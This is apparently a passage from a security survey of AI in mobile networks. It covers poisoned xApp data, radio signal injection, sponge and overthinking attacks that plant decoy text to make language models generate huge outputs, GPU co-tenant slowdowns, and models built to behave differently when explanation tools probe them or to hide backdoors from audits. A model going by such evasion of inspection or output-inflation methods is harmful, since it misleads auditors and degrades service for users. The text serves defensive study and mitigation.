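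The researchers proposed replacing the detector with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It processed every message without crashing and took at most 0.07 seconds for each. But its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.09 to 0.32. Most versions of the original detector scored above 0.75 when no messages were altered.

A simpler repair is for the software to compare each message name with the standard's list of valid names and raise an alarm if it does not match. Skipping unknown names would also prevent the crash, but it would let an attacker hide a malicious message by altering one letter of its name.

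#### Restricting who can write

The most direct protection is to let only the program that receives reports write them to the database and to give every other application read-only access. Open RAN specifications already support this kind of control. The controller must authenticate an xApp before the xApp can use the database, and each xApp's role determines which data it may read or change.

Gajjar and colleagues point out that an operator may assign a role with more rights than the application needs. They add that a signed xApp may contain malicious code that stays inactive until after installation, and that most controllers do not monitor how applications behave once running. Dayaratne and colleagues cite a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group as evidence that database access controls are still weak.

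The receiving program could also sign each record before storing it, so that other applications could detect later changes. This would complement the December 2025 detector, which stores checked records in a shared database and assumes that the controller itself is trustworthy. Without write restrictions or signatures, a malicious xApp could alter those records after the check.

### Altering the signal in the air

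An attacker with a transmitter can falsify the signals a model reads without access to the controller. In *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on how a base station learns where to aim its signal.

A base station with many antennas can concentrate its signal on one phone if it has an estimate of the channel, meaning how the signal from each antenna changes on its way to the phone. The base station transmits known signals called pilots. The phone estimates the channel by comparing the pilots it receives with those that were sent, and a neural network compresses the estimate into 208 bits. The phone sends these bits back, and a second neural network at the base station reconstructs the channel from them.

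The attacker transmits at the same time as the pilots. On one frequency, and ignoring noise, the phone receives

y = h × p + g × z

where p is the pilot, h the channel from the base station, z the attacker's signal and g the attacker's channel. Suppose p = 1, h = 0.8, g = 0.5 and z = 0.4. The phone receives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and concludes that h is 1.0. It compresses this wrong value and sends it back correctly. Error checks on the 208 bits find nothing wrong, because the damage happened before the phone created them.

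In the main test, the attacker's signal was transmitted with about 40% as much energy as the pilots. The data rate fell by 26%, from 3.29 to 2.43 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. Random noise with the same energy lowered it only to 3.28, so the shape of the signal mattered far more than its energy.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who had 32 antennas, accurate timing, the weights of both neural networks and a strong direct path to the phone. Without a direct path, the rate stayed at about 3.2, but it fell to 2.32 if the attacker also knew the exact state of their own channel to the phone. That information would be hard to obtain for a moving phone.

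Signal classifiers are vulnerable in a similar way. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a survey, cites work on a model that recognises modulation, the method used to encode data in a radio signal. In that work, changes too small for people to notice cut the model's accuracy by 50%.

#### Forging the feedback message

Falsifying the channel report may be easier than falsifying the signal it is based on. *Poisoned Feedback* (2010) examined malicious users who send false channel information to a transmitter that serves several receivers. *WHACK* (Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi, 2024) extended such attacks to the compressed feedback that Wi-Fi and 5G use.

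Wi-Fi devices send beamforming feedback unencrypted. *Beamforming Made Malicious* (2024) presents BeamCraft and describes it as the first attack of this kind to manipulate traffic on commercial Wi-Fi equipment.

Encryption with authentication would prevent an outsider from forging another user's feedback. In an article by Northeastern University (2025), the researcher Francesco Restuccia suggests encrypting Wi-Fi control data but warns that this could reduce internet speeds. He also expects a change to the standard to take years. Encryption would not stop a legitimate user from sending false feedback, nor would it stop the pilot attack, in which the phone accurately reports a corrupted measurement.

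The table shows how close each of the main experiments came to a working mobile network.

| Attack | Radio equipment | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| KPI Poisoning (Alimohammadi and colleagues) | Emulated | 62–99% of false figures detected; harm not measured |
| APATE (Aizikovich and colleagues) | Simulated, with working controller software | Attacking cell served about 2.5 times as many phones |
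| Jamming detector (Gajjar and colleagues) | Real, with data altered inside the controller | Accuracy fell to 37.3% at ε = 0.5 |
| Power-saving rApp (Gajjar and colleagues) | Emulated | Chosen answer in up to 68.8% of attempts without the weights |
| Look-alike characters (Dayaratne and colleagues) | Recordings from real phones and an emulator | All ten detectors crashed |
| Pilot attack (Zhai and colleagues) | Simulated | Data rate fell by 26% |

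### Training on altered inputs

Permissions cannot stop a hostile radio signal, so the model itself has to become harder to mislead. In adversarial training, the engineer repeatedly searches for the most harmful small change to each training example and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest loss(f(x + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

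where y is the correct label. For a handover model, the altered examples might understate a cell's load, which would teach the model to rely less on that figure. The drawback is that it might also respond less well to honest reports of crowding.

Gajjar and colleagues tested adversarial training by retraining the jamming detector on 1,500 normal spectrograms and 10,500 altered ones. The attack still succeeded, but the average change it needed rose from about 0.19 to 0.35 on their scale, and a larger change is easier for a separate detector to notice. Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs to smooth its decisions, raised the required change by only 0.05. The adversarial training test somewhat favoured the defender, because the altered training examples came from the same type of surrogate that the attacker used.

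Zhai and colleagues avoided that problem by designing a new attack for each defended system. Before training, the pilot attack caused a reconstruction error equal to 121% of the channel's energy. After training, the old attack caused an error of 44% and the new one caused 59%, so testing only the old attack would have overestimated the protection.

Continually updating the attack during training also helped. In a separate comparison, the error was 130% after training against one fixed attack and 60% after training against an attack that adapted to the model. Even with the better method, training raised the data rate in the main test only from 2.43 to 2.59, recovering about 18% of the speed lost to the attack.

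## Changing the explanation without changing the decision

Unlike evasion, an attack on an explanation keeps the model's answer the same but falsifies the reason an explanation tool gives for it. For example, the tool might report that signal strength caused the handover to cell B when the actual cause was load.

### What operators use explanations for

An engineer who knows which measurements led to a bad handover can tell whether to check a sensor, retrain the model or change a setting. An auditor can use explanations to check whether a supplier's model favours one company's cells. Explanations can also expose attacks. An intrusion detector that clears a connection mainly because of an odd pattern of delays may contain a backdoor.

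Software may act on explanations too. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending them to xApps, so that the response to an alert can target the inputs behind it. If the detector correctly flags an attack but the explanation identifies the wrong feature of the traffic, the xApp might block harmless users and leave the attacker connected.

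### Two ways to explain a handover

Let s be B's signal strength minus A's, and l be B's load minus A's. B's lead over A is then

lead = 1.5s − 1.0l

Here s = −0.2 and l = −0.6, so the lead is −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3. Signal strength counts against the handover, but load counts more strongly in its favor.

Gradient saliency measures how fast the model's output changes with each input. Here the gradient is 1.5 for signal and −1.0 for load, which on its own suggests that signal matters more. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives −0.3 for signal and +0.6 for load. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) points out that these products are the exact contributions when the model is a weighted sum. They are approximate for a neural network.

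LIME, a second method, needs only the model's answers. It makes many artificial inputs by randomly changing the real one, runs the model f on each, and fits a simple weighted sum g that imitates f near the real input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as finding the g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the artificial inputs x′, and π(x′) gives more weight to those close to the real input. The weights of g are the explanation, and Ω(g) penalises explanations that use many input features.

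SHAP, a relative of LIME, takes its weighting from game theory and makes artificial inputs by replacing some of the real values with background values. If it replaces l with 0, which means the cells are equally loaded, the lead falls from 0.3 to −0.3, so load contributed 0.6.

### How the reason can flip while the score barely moves

Suppose a different model moves the phone if B is much better in either signal or load. Its score is max(1.5u, v), where u and v are B's advantages in signal and load. With u = 0.40 and v = 0.61, the score is max(0.60, 0.61) = 0.61. Near these values, only load affects the score, so the gradient is 0 for signal and 1 for load.

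An attacker raises u to 0.41. The score becomes max(0.615, 0.61) = 0.615, a change of 0.005, but the gradient is now 1.5 for signal and 0 for load, so the explanation has switched completely from load to signal.

Neither explanation is badly wrong here, because the two reasons were almost equally strong. But a large network contains thousands of such switch points, and tiny changes to many inputs can cross a lot of them at once. Dombrowski and colleagues used this to alter a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched the explanation for a picture of a cat. They attacked six explanation methods with 100 images each. The classification never changed, and the model's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

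### Searching for the most misleading input

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, state the attacker's problem as

minimise over δ: λ × max(R(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ), 0) − D(x, x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here y is the model's original answer, f_y its score, and R the highest score among the other answers. D measures how much the explanation has changed, for instance by adding up the changes in each input's importance.

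The term multiplied by λ penalises changing the decision. In the handover example, B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.3, so the penalty is max(0.3 − 0.6, 0) = 0, and it stays at zero until A's score exceeds B's. Because the formula subtracts D, the search favours changes that distort the explanation most.

Each test attacked an image classifier on 200 images and compared the order of importance before and after the attack. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For a normally trained digit classifier, the correlation was 0.91 at ε = 0.05, 0.37 at 0.2 and −0.09 at 0.3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the largest of these changes is easy to see. On photographs, a much fainter change of 8/255 lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

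The same paper shows why evasion usually changes the explanation too. If the contributions to each cell's score add up to that score, overturning B's lead of 0.3 means shifting the contributions for the two cells by at least 0.3 in total. Earlier researchers had found it easy to hide an evasion attack from an explanation tool, but they had checked the explanation for only one answer. An operator should therefore have the tool explain both the chosen cell and the runner-up. This does not by itself detect an attack, because measuring the shift requires the original input, which only the attacker has.

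### A model that recognises artificial inputs

A dishonest supplier can build the deception into the model. Slack and colleagues observed that the inputs LIME and SHAP generate often look unlike real data, so a second classifier can learn to tell them apart. The finished model is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is the model the supplier wants to use and ψ is a harmless one. Real cases get f's decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure ψ.

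Slack and colleagues tried this on three sets of records, covering criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. The hidden model f based its decisions only on race or gender, and a random forest of 100 trees identified the artificial records. They report that LIME and SHAP explanations did not show race or gender as important.

An xApp supplier could use the method to hide that its model favours a business partner's cells. Artificial inputs may be especially easy to spot in network data, because many network measurements depend on one another. Random noise can produce a cell with 95% load and excellent throughput for every phone, or a connection whose average packet is longer than its longest one.

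Gradient methods have a similar weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's gradients can take any value in directions that lead away from real data. Suppose that throughput always equals 1 − load. A supplier can add (load + throughput − 1) to the score without affecting any real decision, since that expression is always 0. The load term −1.0 × load then becomes throughput − 1, and the gradient for load changes from −1 to 0, so an engineer would conclude that the model ignores load.

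### Backdoors that cover their tracks

Explanation tools tend to highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor because the model reacts to the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes two attacks that prevent this. In both, the trigger changes the model's decision. A red-herring attack also makes the explanation point to harmless features, while a full disguise keeps the explanation the same as it would be without the trigger.

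The second version is harder to notice because every explanation looks normal for its input. Both require control over training or the finished weights. The researchers demonstrated both versions on images and also used a red-herring attack against a malware classifier.

An attacker can also use a trigger to switch only the explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, cites work by Viering and colleagues, who changed a network's weights so that it produced false explanations unless a trigger restored the true ones. A supplier could use such a trigger to pass an inspection.

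### Evidence from networks and chips

Perin and colleagues warn that all three methods threaten intrusion detectors in future networks, but they did not test an attack. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations changed when an attacker tried to fool the detector itself. Even with the most stable explanation method, the average similarity between explanations before and after the attack was only 0.45, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The paper left attacks on the explanation itself to later work. The case for a serious threat to Open RAN therefore rests mainly on experiments with images and personal records.

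There is even less evidence at chip level. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) describe bit-flip attacks as a way to lower a model's accuracy or steer its predictions, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses bit flips or hardware faults to falsify explanations. Such an attack should be possible in principle. For example, flipping the sign bit of load's contribution would turn +0.6 into −0.6. The contributions would then add up to −0.9 instead of the lead of 0.3, so a simple sum check would catch the error. An intruder who can write to the database where the tool stores its results could much more easily replace all the figures with a consistent set.

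### A false explanation or a corrupted model

A strange explanation may accurately describe a model that someone has tampered with. If a bit flip changes the load weight to 0, B's lead becomes −0.3 and the phone stays in A. A sound explanation tool then correctly reports that signal strength determined the choice, which points the engineer towards the fault.

| Situation | Decision | Main reason reported | What is at fault |
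|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy system | Move to B | A's load | Nothing |
| Attack on the explanation | Move to B | Signal strength | The explanation |
| Load weight changed to 0 | Stay in A | Signal strength | The model |
| Trojan in the chip, explanation from a clean copy | Stay in A | A's load | The chip |

In two of these cases, the explanation gives signal strength as the reason for the decision, but a checksum would detect only a changed weight. The trojan case follows from the design by Warnecke and colleagues, which swaps weights inside the accelerator and leaves the stored model untouched. An engineer who generates an explanation from the stored model on a laptop gets an accurate explanation of a computation that the chip never performed. Comparing the stored model's decision with the chip's would reveal the mismatch.

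The explanation tool also needs testing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared a tool's explanations of a trained model with its explanations of the same network given random weights. If the two look alike, the explanations don't reflect what the model learned.

### Smoothing and training for stable explanations

Smoothing replaces each sharp switch point with a gradual curve when the tool computes the explanation, and leaves the model that makes the decisions unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the function max(0, z) with

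(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β gives a gentler curve, and they found a value around 1 works well. In the example with u and v, the smoothed gradients with β = 1 are about 0.75 for signal and 0.50 for load before and after the attack.

In tests, smoothing restored the original explanations. An attacker who knows about it can target the smoothed version directly, but this was considerably harder. Smoothing requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, while a common alternative, averaging over noisy copies of the input, typically needs 10 to 50 of each. However, the tool then explains a slightly different model. For example, the real score before the attack depended only on load, but the smoothed explanation gives signal the larger gradient.

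Boopathy and colleagues instead changed the training. Their method searches for the small input change that most distorts the explanation and adds that distortion, multiplied by a factor γ, to the usual loss. On photographs with changes of 8/255, the rank correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.95, compared with 0.88 for ordinary adversarial training. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 77% to 66%, a large drop for a model that controls a network. The protection also weakened quickly when changes were larger than those used in training. For digits, the correlation fell from 0.91 at ε = 0.3 to 0.50 at 0.35.

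### Why stable and matching explanations can still be wrong

A stability test makes small changes to an input and checks whether the explanation still ranks the same features as most important. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, keeps a change only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence moves by no more than 0.05. This separates an unstable explanation from a real change of decision. The test doesn't show whether an explanation is correct, because a tool that always listed "signal strength" would get a perfect score.

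Getting the same explanation on repeated runs is even weaker evidence that the explanation is correct. In *Extending XReason* (2025), SHAP gave identical results on repeated runs of an intrusion detector, but its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14 with those from a formal method that finds the smallest set of features responsible for a prediction. The correlation may be low partly because the two methods measure different things.

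Agreement between explanation methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared explanations on four public datasets of network traffic. Average rank correlations between pairs of explanations were only 0.26 to 0.31, although some pairs also involved different models, which may validly use different features. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP explanations of the same neural network had a correlation of −0.14.

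Two other methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, reached 0.97 on another collection. Both explain an input by comparing it with a reference input, and here both used the same rule to choose the reference, so a poor reference could distort both explanations in the same way.

The team also modified the methods to respect rules of network traffic, for example that a maximum cannot be below an average. Average agreement among the modified methods was 0.37, compared with 0.22 among the standard ones. But on neural networks, LIME's average faithfulness score fell from 0.28 to −0.07. This score measures whether the output changes as an explanation predicts when its highest-ranked features are replaced with average values. Those replacements can create impossible traffic, so the score is not conclusive either.

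The rules still help against a model like that of Slack and colleagues. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a tool queries only valid inputs, two models that behave identically on those inputs get identical explanations. A supplier therefore can't change the explanation by hiding different behaviour among invalid inputs. It could still hide such behaviour among inputs that obey the rules but never occur in practice.

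Operators can use these tools only where explanations arrive quickly enough. The modified LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation and DeepLIFT about 7 milliseconds, so an xApp that must respond within a second could wait only for DeepLIFT. For audits, where time matters less, an engineer can compare recorded handovers that are nearly identical except for load. If the model's choices do not vary with load, an explanation that attributes them to load is doubtful. This test uses only real inputs, so a model cannot evade it by recognising artificial ones.

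## Overloading the chip to degrade service

An attacker can do harm by slowing the chip down, even if the model's weights, answers and explanations stay correct. On a shared AI-RAN server, the radio software is the most exposed because it has the tightest deadlines.

5G divides time into slots, commonly 0.5 or 1 millisecond long. After phones transmit in a slot, the base station has to turn the signal back into bits and tell each phone whether its data arrived. If it finishes late, the phone may have to send the data again, even if the base station decoded it correctly. Wu, Milenković and colleagues (2026) warn in *Eunoia* that when retransmissions pile up, phones lose synchronisation with the network and cells drop out of service.

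The deadline depends on the task. *ScaleRAN* (Hamard, Leguay and colleagues, 2026) allows 0.5 milliseconds for error-correction decoding, which takes up most of the GPU's time in uplink processing. *Beaver* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allows 1.5 milliseconds for all the processing of an uplink slot and 0.375 milliseconds for a downlink slot.

### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input chosen to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2021 paper. When they knew a language model's weights, they increased its energy use and delay about 30-fold, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026). They also used a single input to slow a commercial translation service, whose weights they didn't know, from about 1 millisecond to several seconds. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) puts the largest increase at 6,000-fold.

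Some sponge examples exploit chips that skip multiplications by zero. If 700 of the 1,000 values entering a layer are normally zero, the chip does 300 multiplications for each unit in that layer. An input that leaves only 100 zeros triples this to 900, and no input can raise it above 1,000. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simpler attacks, based on nearly uniform images, worked about as well as the original sponge images and took a fraction of the time to compute.

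Other sponge examples exploit models that take more steps for some inputs than for others. A translation model runs longer when it produces more words, and some classifiers stop early when they are confident. These attacks can cause much larger slowdowns, because the number of steps may have no fixed limit.

Neither method has much effect on a model with fixed computation. The simplified handover model does two multiplications per cell whatever the phone reports, and a larger network also does the same amount of work for every input if its chip does not skip zeros. Most models that take a dozen KPMs as input are therefore poor targets, although an attacker could still add work by sending more reports.

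The radio software's decoder is a less obvious target. It corrects errors in repeated passes and may need more of them when the signal is noisy, so a hostile transmitter could in principle slow it down. Engineers limit the number of passes, and an operator is safe from this attack if it reserves enough capacity for the maximum. For this reason, Hamard and colleagues used 35 passes in every test.

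An attacker can also build the slowdown into the model. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) corrupted training so that every input took more energy and time to process, which removed almost all the benefit of a zero-skipping accelerator. In federated learning, an attacker could do this by controlling a few of the updates.

### Forcing a language model into long answers

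A language model produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. If reading the prompt takes t₀ and each token takes t₁, an answer of N tokens takes about

t₀ + N × t₁

so the attacker tries to make N as large as possible.

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) collects recent results. Engorgio, a 2025 attack that requires the model's weights, finds prompts that suppress the marker that ends a response. Its outputs were 2 to 13 times as long as normal and typically reached over 90% of the length limit. AutoDoS works without access to the model and increased response times more than 250-fold. ReasoningBomb targets models that reason before answering and made them generate an average of 18,759 tokens per prompt, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions.

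An attacker can also slow a model down while it answers someone else's question. *OverThink* (2025) hides decoy puzzles in public text that the model may read for its answer. The model uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still answers correctly, so the user notices only the delay or the bill. *Chatter Attack* (November 2026) also considers text planted in documents and code, and warns that the delay could stop a robot or vehicle from reacting in time.

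These figures may overstate the effect on a well-run service. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that most attacks that lengthen a model's output work poorly against production systems. It instead attacks the scheduler, the software that decides which requests run and when.

### How radio and AI jobs slow each other down

A GPU contains many processors called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The Nvidia H200 has 132. Each SM has its own arithmetic units and a small, fast memory, but all of them share a larger cache and the connection to main memory.

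Yao and colleagues ran Nvidia's radio software on an H200 alongside various AI jobs and found three sources of delay. A radio job may have to wait because an AI job occupies every SM, and the GPU does not interrupt work that has started. Once the radio job starts, it may compete with the AI job for the arithmetic units of the same SM. Even if they use different SMs, the two jobs compete for the cache and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move to and from main memory.

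Separating the SMs solved the first two problems. When an arithmetic-heavy AI job ran on the same SMs, every uplink slot missed its deadline. With the job on separate SMs, the slowest 0.1% of slots took at least 1.260 milliseconds, almost the same as the 1.248 milliseconds without the job.

It did not solve the third. A language model reads its weights from main memory repeatedly as it produces tokens. When the team ran Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters on separate SMs, 93% of slots still missed the deadline.

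A chip-sharing system can look safer than it is when tested with a light AI job. The original test of YinYangRAN, an earlier system, used a small forecasting model that took up 0.6 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Yao and colleagues reproduced that test and saw no missed deadlines. When they replaced the forecaster with matrix multiplication typical of a language model, which used 3,648 gigabytes per second, 99.98% of slots were late.

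Hamard and colleagues found that long AI jobs do the most harm when they also fill the SMs assigned to them. An image classifier that took 6.39 milliseconds per run caused few missed deadlines, probably because it left some SMs free. A 40-layer network with 2,048 units per layer caused many because it blocked the SMs when the radio software needed them back.

Wu and colleagues connected four emulated phones to a private 5G network over the air and ran a 70-billion-parameter language model for controlling robots on the same GPU as the network. Without GPU management, uplink processing took more than 3 milliseconds, and the radio network stalled at 120 seconds.

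### A tenant that causes the delay on purpose

All those experiments used ordinary AI jobs or test programs, so applying their results to a hostile customer is an inference. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) tested a deliberate attack, but not on radio software.

One attack targets the unit in each SM that fetches data from memory. When this unit is full, requests from a program that started earlier can go ahead of those from one that started later. The attacker runs a single group of 32 threads that keeps making requests, each designed to take as long as possible. A victim program on the same part of the SM then gets only about one request through every 33,000 clock cycles.

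On an H100, the attack slowed one of Nvidia's standard matrix multiplications 563-fold. A Fourier transform slowed 35-fold when the attacker occupied just one of the victim's SMs, because a program cannot finish until its last part does. A loop that read nothing from memory slowed only 1.4-fold.

If radio software were slowed as much as the Fourier transform was, a step that normally takes 50 microseconds would take about 1.8 milliseconds, longer than the uplink deadline. Radio software starts new GPU jobs for every slot, so an attacker's already-running program would usually be older. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI-RAN server. The attack requires the two programs to share an SM, so giving each customer separate SMs stops it.

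### From ten requests to a slow network

An attacker who can crash a GPU with memory errors or has hijacked its cluster does not need to send computationally heavy requests, but any customer of a language model can send them. Suppose a site has separate SMs but shared memory bandwidth, as in Yao and colleagues' test, and customers normally keep the model busy 2% of the time. If 93% of slots are late while the model is busy, about 0.02 × 93% = 1.9% are late overall, and retransmissions cover the loss without anyone noticing.

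A customer then sends ten prompts that each produce 18,759 tokens. If the model produces 100 tokens a second and handles one request at a time, each answer takes 188 seconds and the whole burst takes 31 minutes. The model now reads its weights continuously, and 93% of slots are late. If m is the share of late slots, C the normal capacity, and phones must resend all the data in a late slot, useful throughput is

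C × (1 − m)

It falls from 98% of capacity to 7%. In practice, many phones would probably lose their connection first.

This is close to a worst case because the test used 13 busy cells with the most memory-intensive radio settings. A quiet site would have more time to spare. A server that handles several requests together would also finish the burst sooner, but it would still read the weights throughout.

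*Deadline-Driven Hierarchical Agentic Resource Sharing for AI Services and RAN Functions* (2026) notes that each answer takes up more GPU memory as it grows. This leaves less room for requests from the model's other customers, whose service suffers too.

### Dividing the GPU

Giving the radio software its own GPU prevents all of this, but wastes a lot of capacity. *WEAVER* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that radio processing leaves 40–85% of a GPU unused. Nvidia offers three ways to share a GPU instead.

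| Method | What it separates | Time to change the split (Xue and colleagues) | Time to change the split (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | SMs and memory | About 7 seconds | 1.06 seconds |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Limits each program's share of the SMs | About 0.3 seconds | 0.56 seconds |
| Green Contexts | SMs only | About 10 microseconds | 1.8 microseconds |

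At 0.5 milliseconds per slot, 0.3 seconds is 600 slots and 7 seconds is 14,000. With MIG or MPS, the operator therefore has to choose a split in advance and keep it when traffic changes suddenly. The Green Contexts times are for switching between splits that the software prepared earlier.

A fixed split is either risky or wasteful. Altarazi and Abdel-Rahman calculated in *Stochastic AI Model Placement for AI-and-RAN Coexistence in 6G Networks* (2026) that reserving enough for average radio demand leaves too little in 24–47% of intervals. Xue and colleagues found that reserving enough SMs for each second's peak takes 2.4 to 2.7 times as many as adjusting the split to demand. A fixed split sized for the highest peak would waste more.

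MIG is still the safest of the three for running a stranger's program. Han and Talbot report that it stops their attack, and it also gives each customer a separate share of memory. Green Contexts should stop the same attack if the operator enforces separate SMs, but they would leave memory bandwidth exposed.

#### Putting radio work first

Strict priority gives the radio software whatever it needs in each slot and leaves the rest for AI jobs. Because the GPU does not interrupt running work, the operator has to predict the radio demand and free the SMs in time. Hamard and colleagues' best controller met the deadline in 99.96% of slots and reserved, on average, 4.8 more of the 48 SMs than necessary. If every slot carried uplink data, the remaining 0.04% would still mean almost one late slot per second.

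The radio software also needs priority for memory bandwidth. Beaver pauses AI jobs when the radio software needs to read or write a lot of data. This cut late slots from 93% to below 0.1%, but reduced the language model's throughput by 26%.

Wu and colleagues point out that models that control the network need the same priority as radio processing. If the operator treats a handover model as an ordinary AI job, a burst of compute-heavy requests could delay its decisions even when every radio slot finishes on time.

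These systems mostly rely on AI programs to cooperate. ScaleRAN requires each program to call a library that switches it to its new share of SMs, and a hostile program could skip that call. Beaver inserts the pauses by rewriting the program's code, which works only if the code is available in a suitable form. Xue and colleagues assume that the operator controls the training software and leave stronger isolation from outside customers to future work. Fast sharing therefore suits an operator that runs its own software and accepts only prompts or data from customers. Programs written by customers should run under MIG or on another GPU.

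### Limiting what each customer can use

When customers can send only prompts, a limit on output length directly restricts N. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, each answer in the example takes at most 10 seconds instead of 188, and the ten requests take under two minutes. The limit wastes no capacity because it reserves none, but it cuts off legitimate long answers. It also has to count the reasoning tokens that users do not see, or attacks like OverThink will get around it.

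An attacker can still send many requests of the maximum length, so the operator also needs a quota for each customer. The quota should count GPU time or tokens rather than requests, because ten requests were enough to cause the overload. If the quota limits the attacker to 2% of the model's time, the model is busy at most 4% of the time and about 3.7% of slots are late. An attacker with 20 accounts could still use 40% of the model's time, so the operator also has to make it hard to get many accounts.

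Rigid quotas can waste as much as fixed partitions. If 50 customers each have 2% of the available time and only ten are active, 80% goes unused. Letting active customers borrow idle time avoids most of that waste, provided their total use stays below what the radio software can tolerate. ETSI's specification requires per-customer limits, but none of these AI-RAN papers measures how well such limits work against an attacker.

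## Which levels of attack matter most

An operator with a limited security budget has to decide which attacks to guard against first. The table compares the six attack levels and gives the strongest demonstration of each.

| Attack level | Access needed | Skill and cost | Reach | Persistence | Ease of detection | Strongest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Design files, design tools or the factory | Very high | Every chip with the altered design | Until someone replaces the chip | Very hard without the design | A trojan on a working FPGA made a model misread 78% of triggered images |
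| Stored weights | A program on the same machine | High, but published attack code lowers it | One copy of a model, or a whole server | Until a clean reload | Easy with checksums on every weight | A GPU program took over its host computer with ECC on |
| Running computation | A coil or wire near the chip, or a share of an FPGA | High skill, fairly cheap equipment | One device | Often one calculation, sometimes until a reload | Moderate, since many attempts crash the device | Electromagnetic pulses disabled models on a commercial AI chip |
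| Configuration | A management interface, an update or a build tool | Low for an exposed cluster, high for an FPGA file | One machine, or every site that installs an update | Until the operator restores clean files | Easy for an altered signed file, hard for a compromised build tool | Criminals ran their own jobs on hijacked AI clusters |
| Training data | Phones, a data partner or the labelling rules | Low to moderate | Every site that uses the model | Until retraining on clean data | Hard if a trigger is rare | A poisoned intrusion detector let through most attack traffic with the trigger |
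| Live inputs | A modified phone or cell, a transmitter or an xApp | Low for false reports, high for precise radio signals | The decisions that use the input | While the false inputs continue | Moderate, by comparing sources | An xApp cut a jamming detector's accuracy to 37.3% on a testbed with real radios |

Overload attacks need no row of their own. Costly prompts are live inputs, and a program that slows its neighbours disturbs running computation.

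The demonstrations differ in how closely they matched conditions in a working network. Only the live-input experiment used real radios. The hijacked clusters are the only example of an attack by criminals rather than researchers.

### Likelihood and severity

A severe attack may be very unlikely, and a likely one may do little harm. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) defines risk as a function of both likelihood and harm. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, multiply the two:

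risk exposure = probability of an attack × cost of its consequences

Suppose false phone reports cause 200 incidents a year at €1,000 each, an expected loss of €200,000, and a trojan that disabled the whole network would cost €100 million. If the chance of such a shutdown in a given year is 1 in 100, the expected loss is €1 million, five times the loss from phone reports. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only €10,000. No public data shows which probability is closer to the truth, so we can't set priorities by calculation alone.

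An attack is generally more likely when more people have the access it requires. Anyone can buy a phone, but few people can alter a chip's design. An attack's reach and persistence are a rough guide to its severity, and by that measure attacks on chip design are the most severe.

Configuration attacks rank high in both likelihood and potential damage. Criminals have already found clusters that accept jobs without a password, and a single malicious update can affect every site that installs it. People debating whether to protect data or hardware first can easily overlook this level.

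### Incidents on the public record

Raff and colleagues looked for attacks on models that took place outside research and with harmful intent. They examined eight well-known examples, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation, and found that many did not qualify. Academics had carried out some of the attacks, and in other cases the people who found a weakness had reported it to the company to be fixed.

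Among the eight examples, the attacks on live inputs include a theft involving a government tax system, which Raff and colleagues classify as evasion, and a bypass of the antivirus product Cylance. The people who found the bypass copied text that Cylance trusted into malicious files, and Cylance then rated the files harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a newer test in which changing a few bytes of a file misled a detector in commercial use.

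The best-known case of corrupted training data is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users taught it to write racist messages without using any machine-learning technique. At the configuration level, the ShadowRay campaigns and the malicious model files on Hugging Face are well documented.

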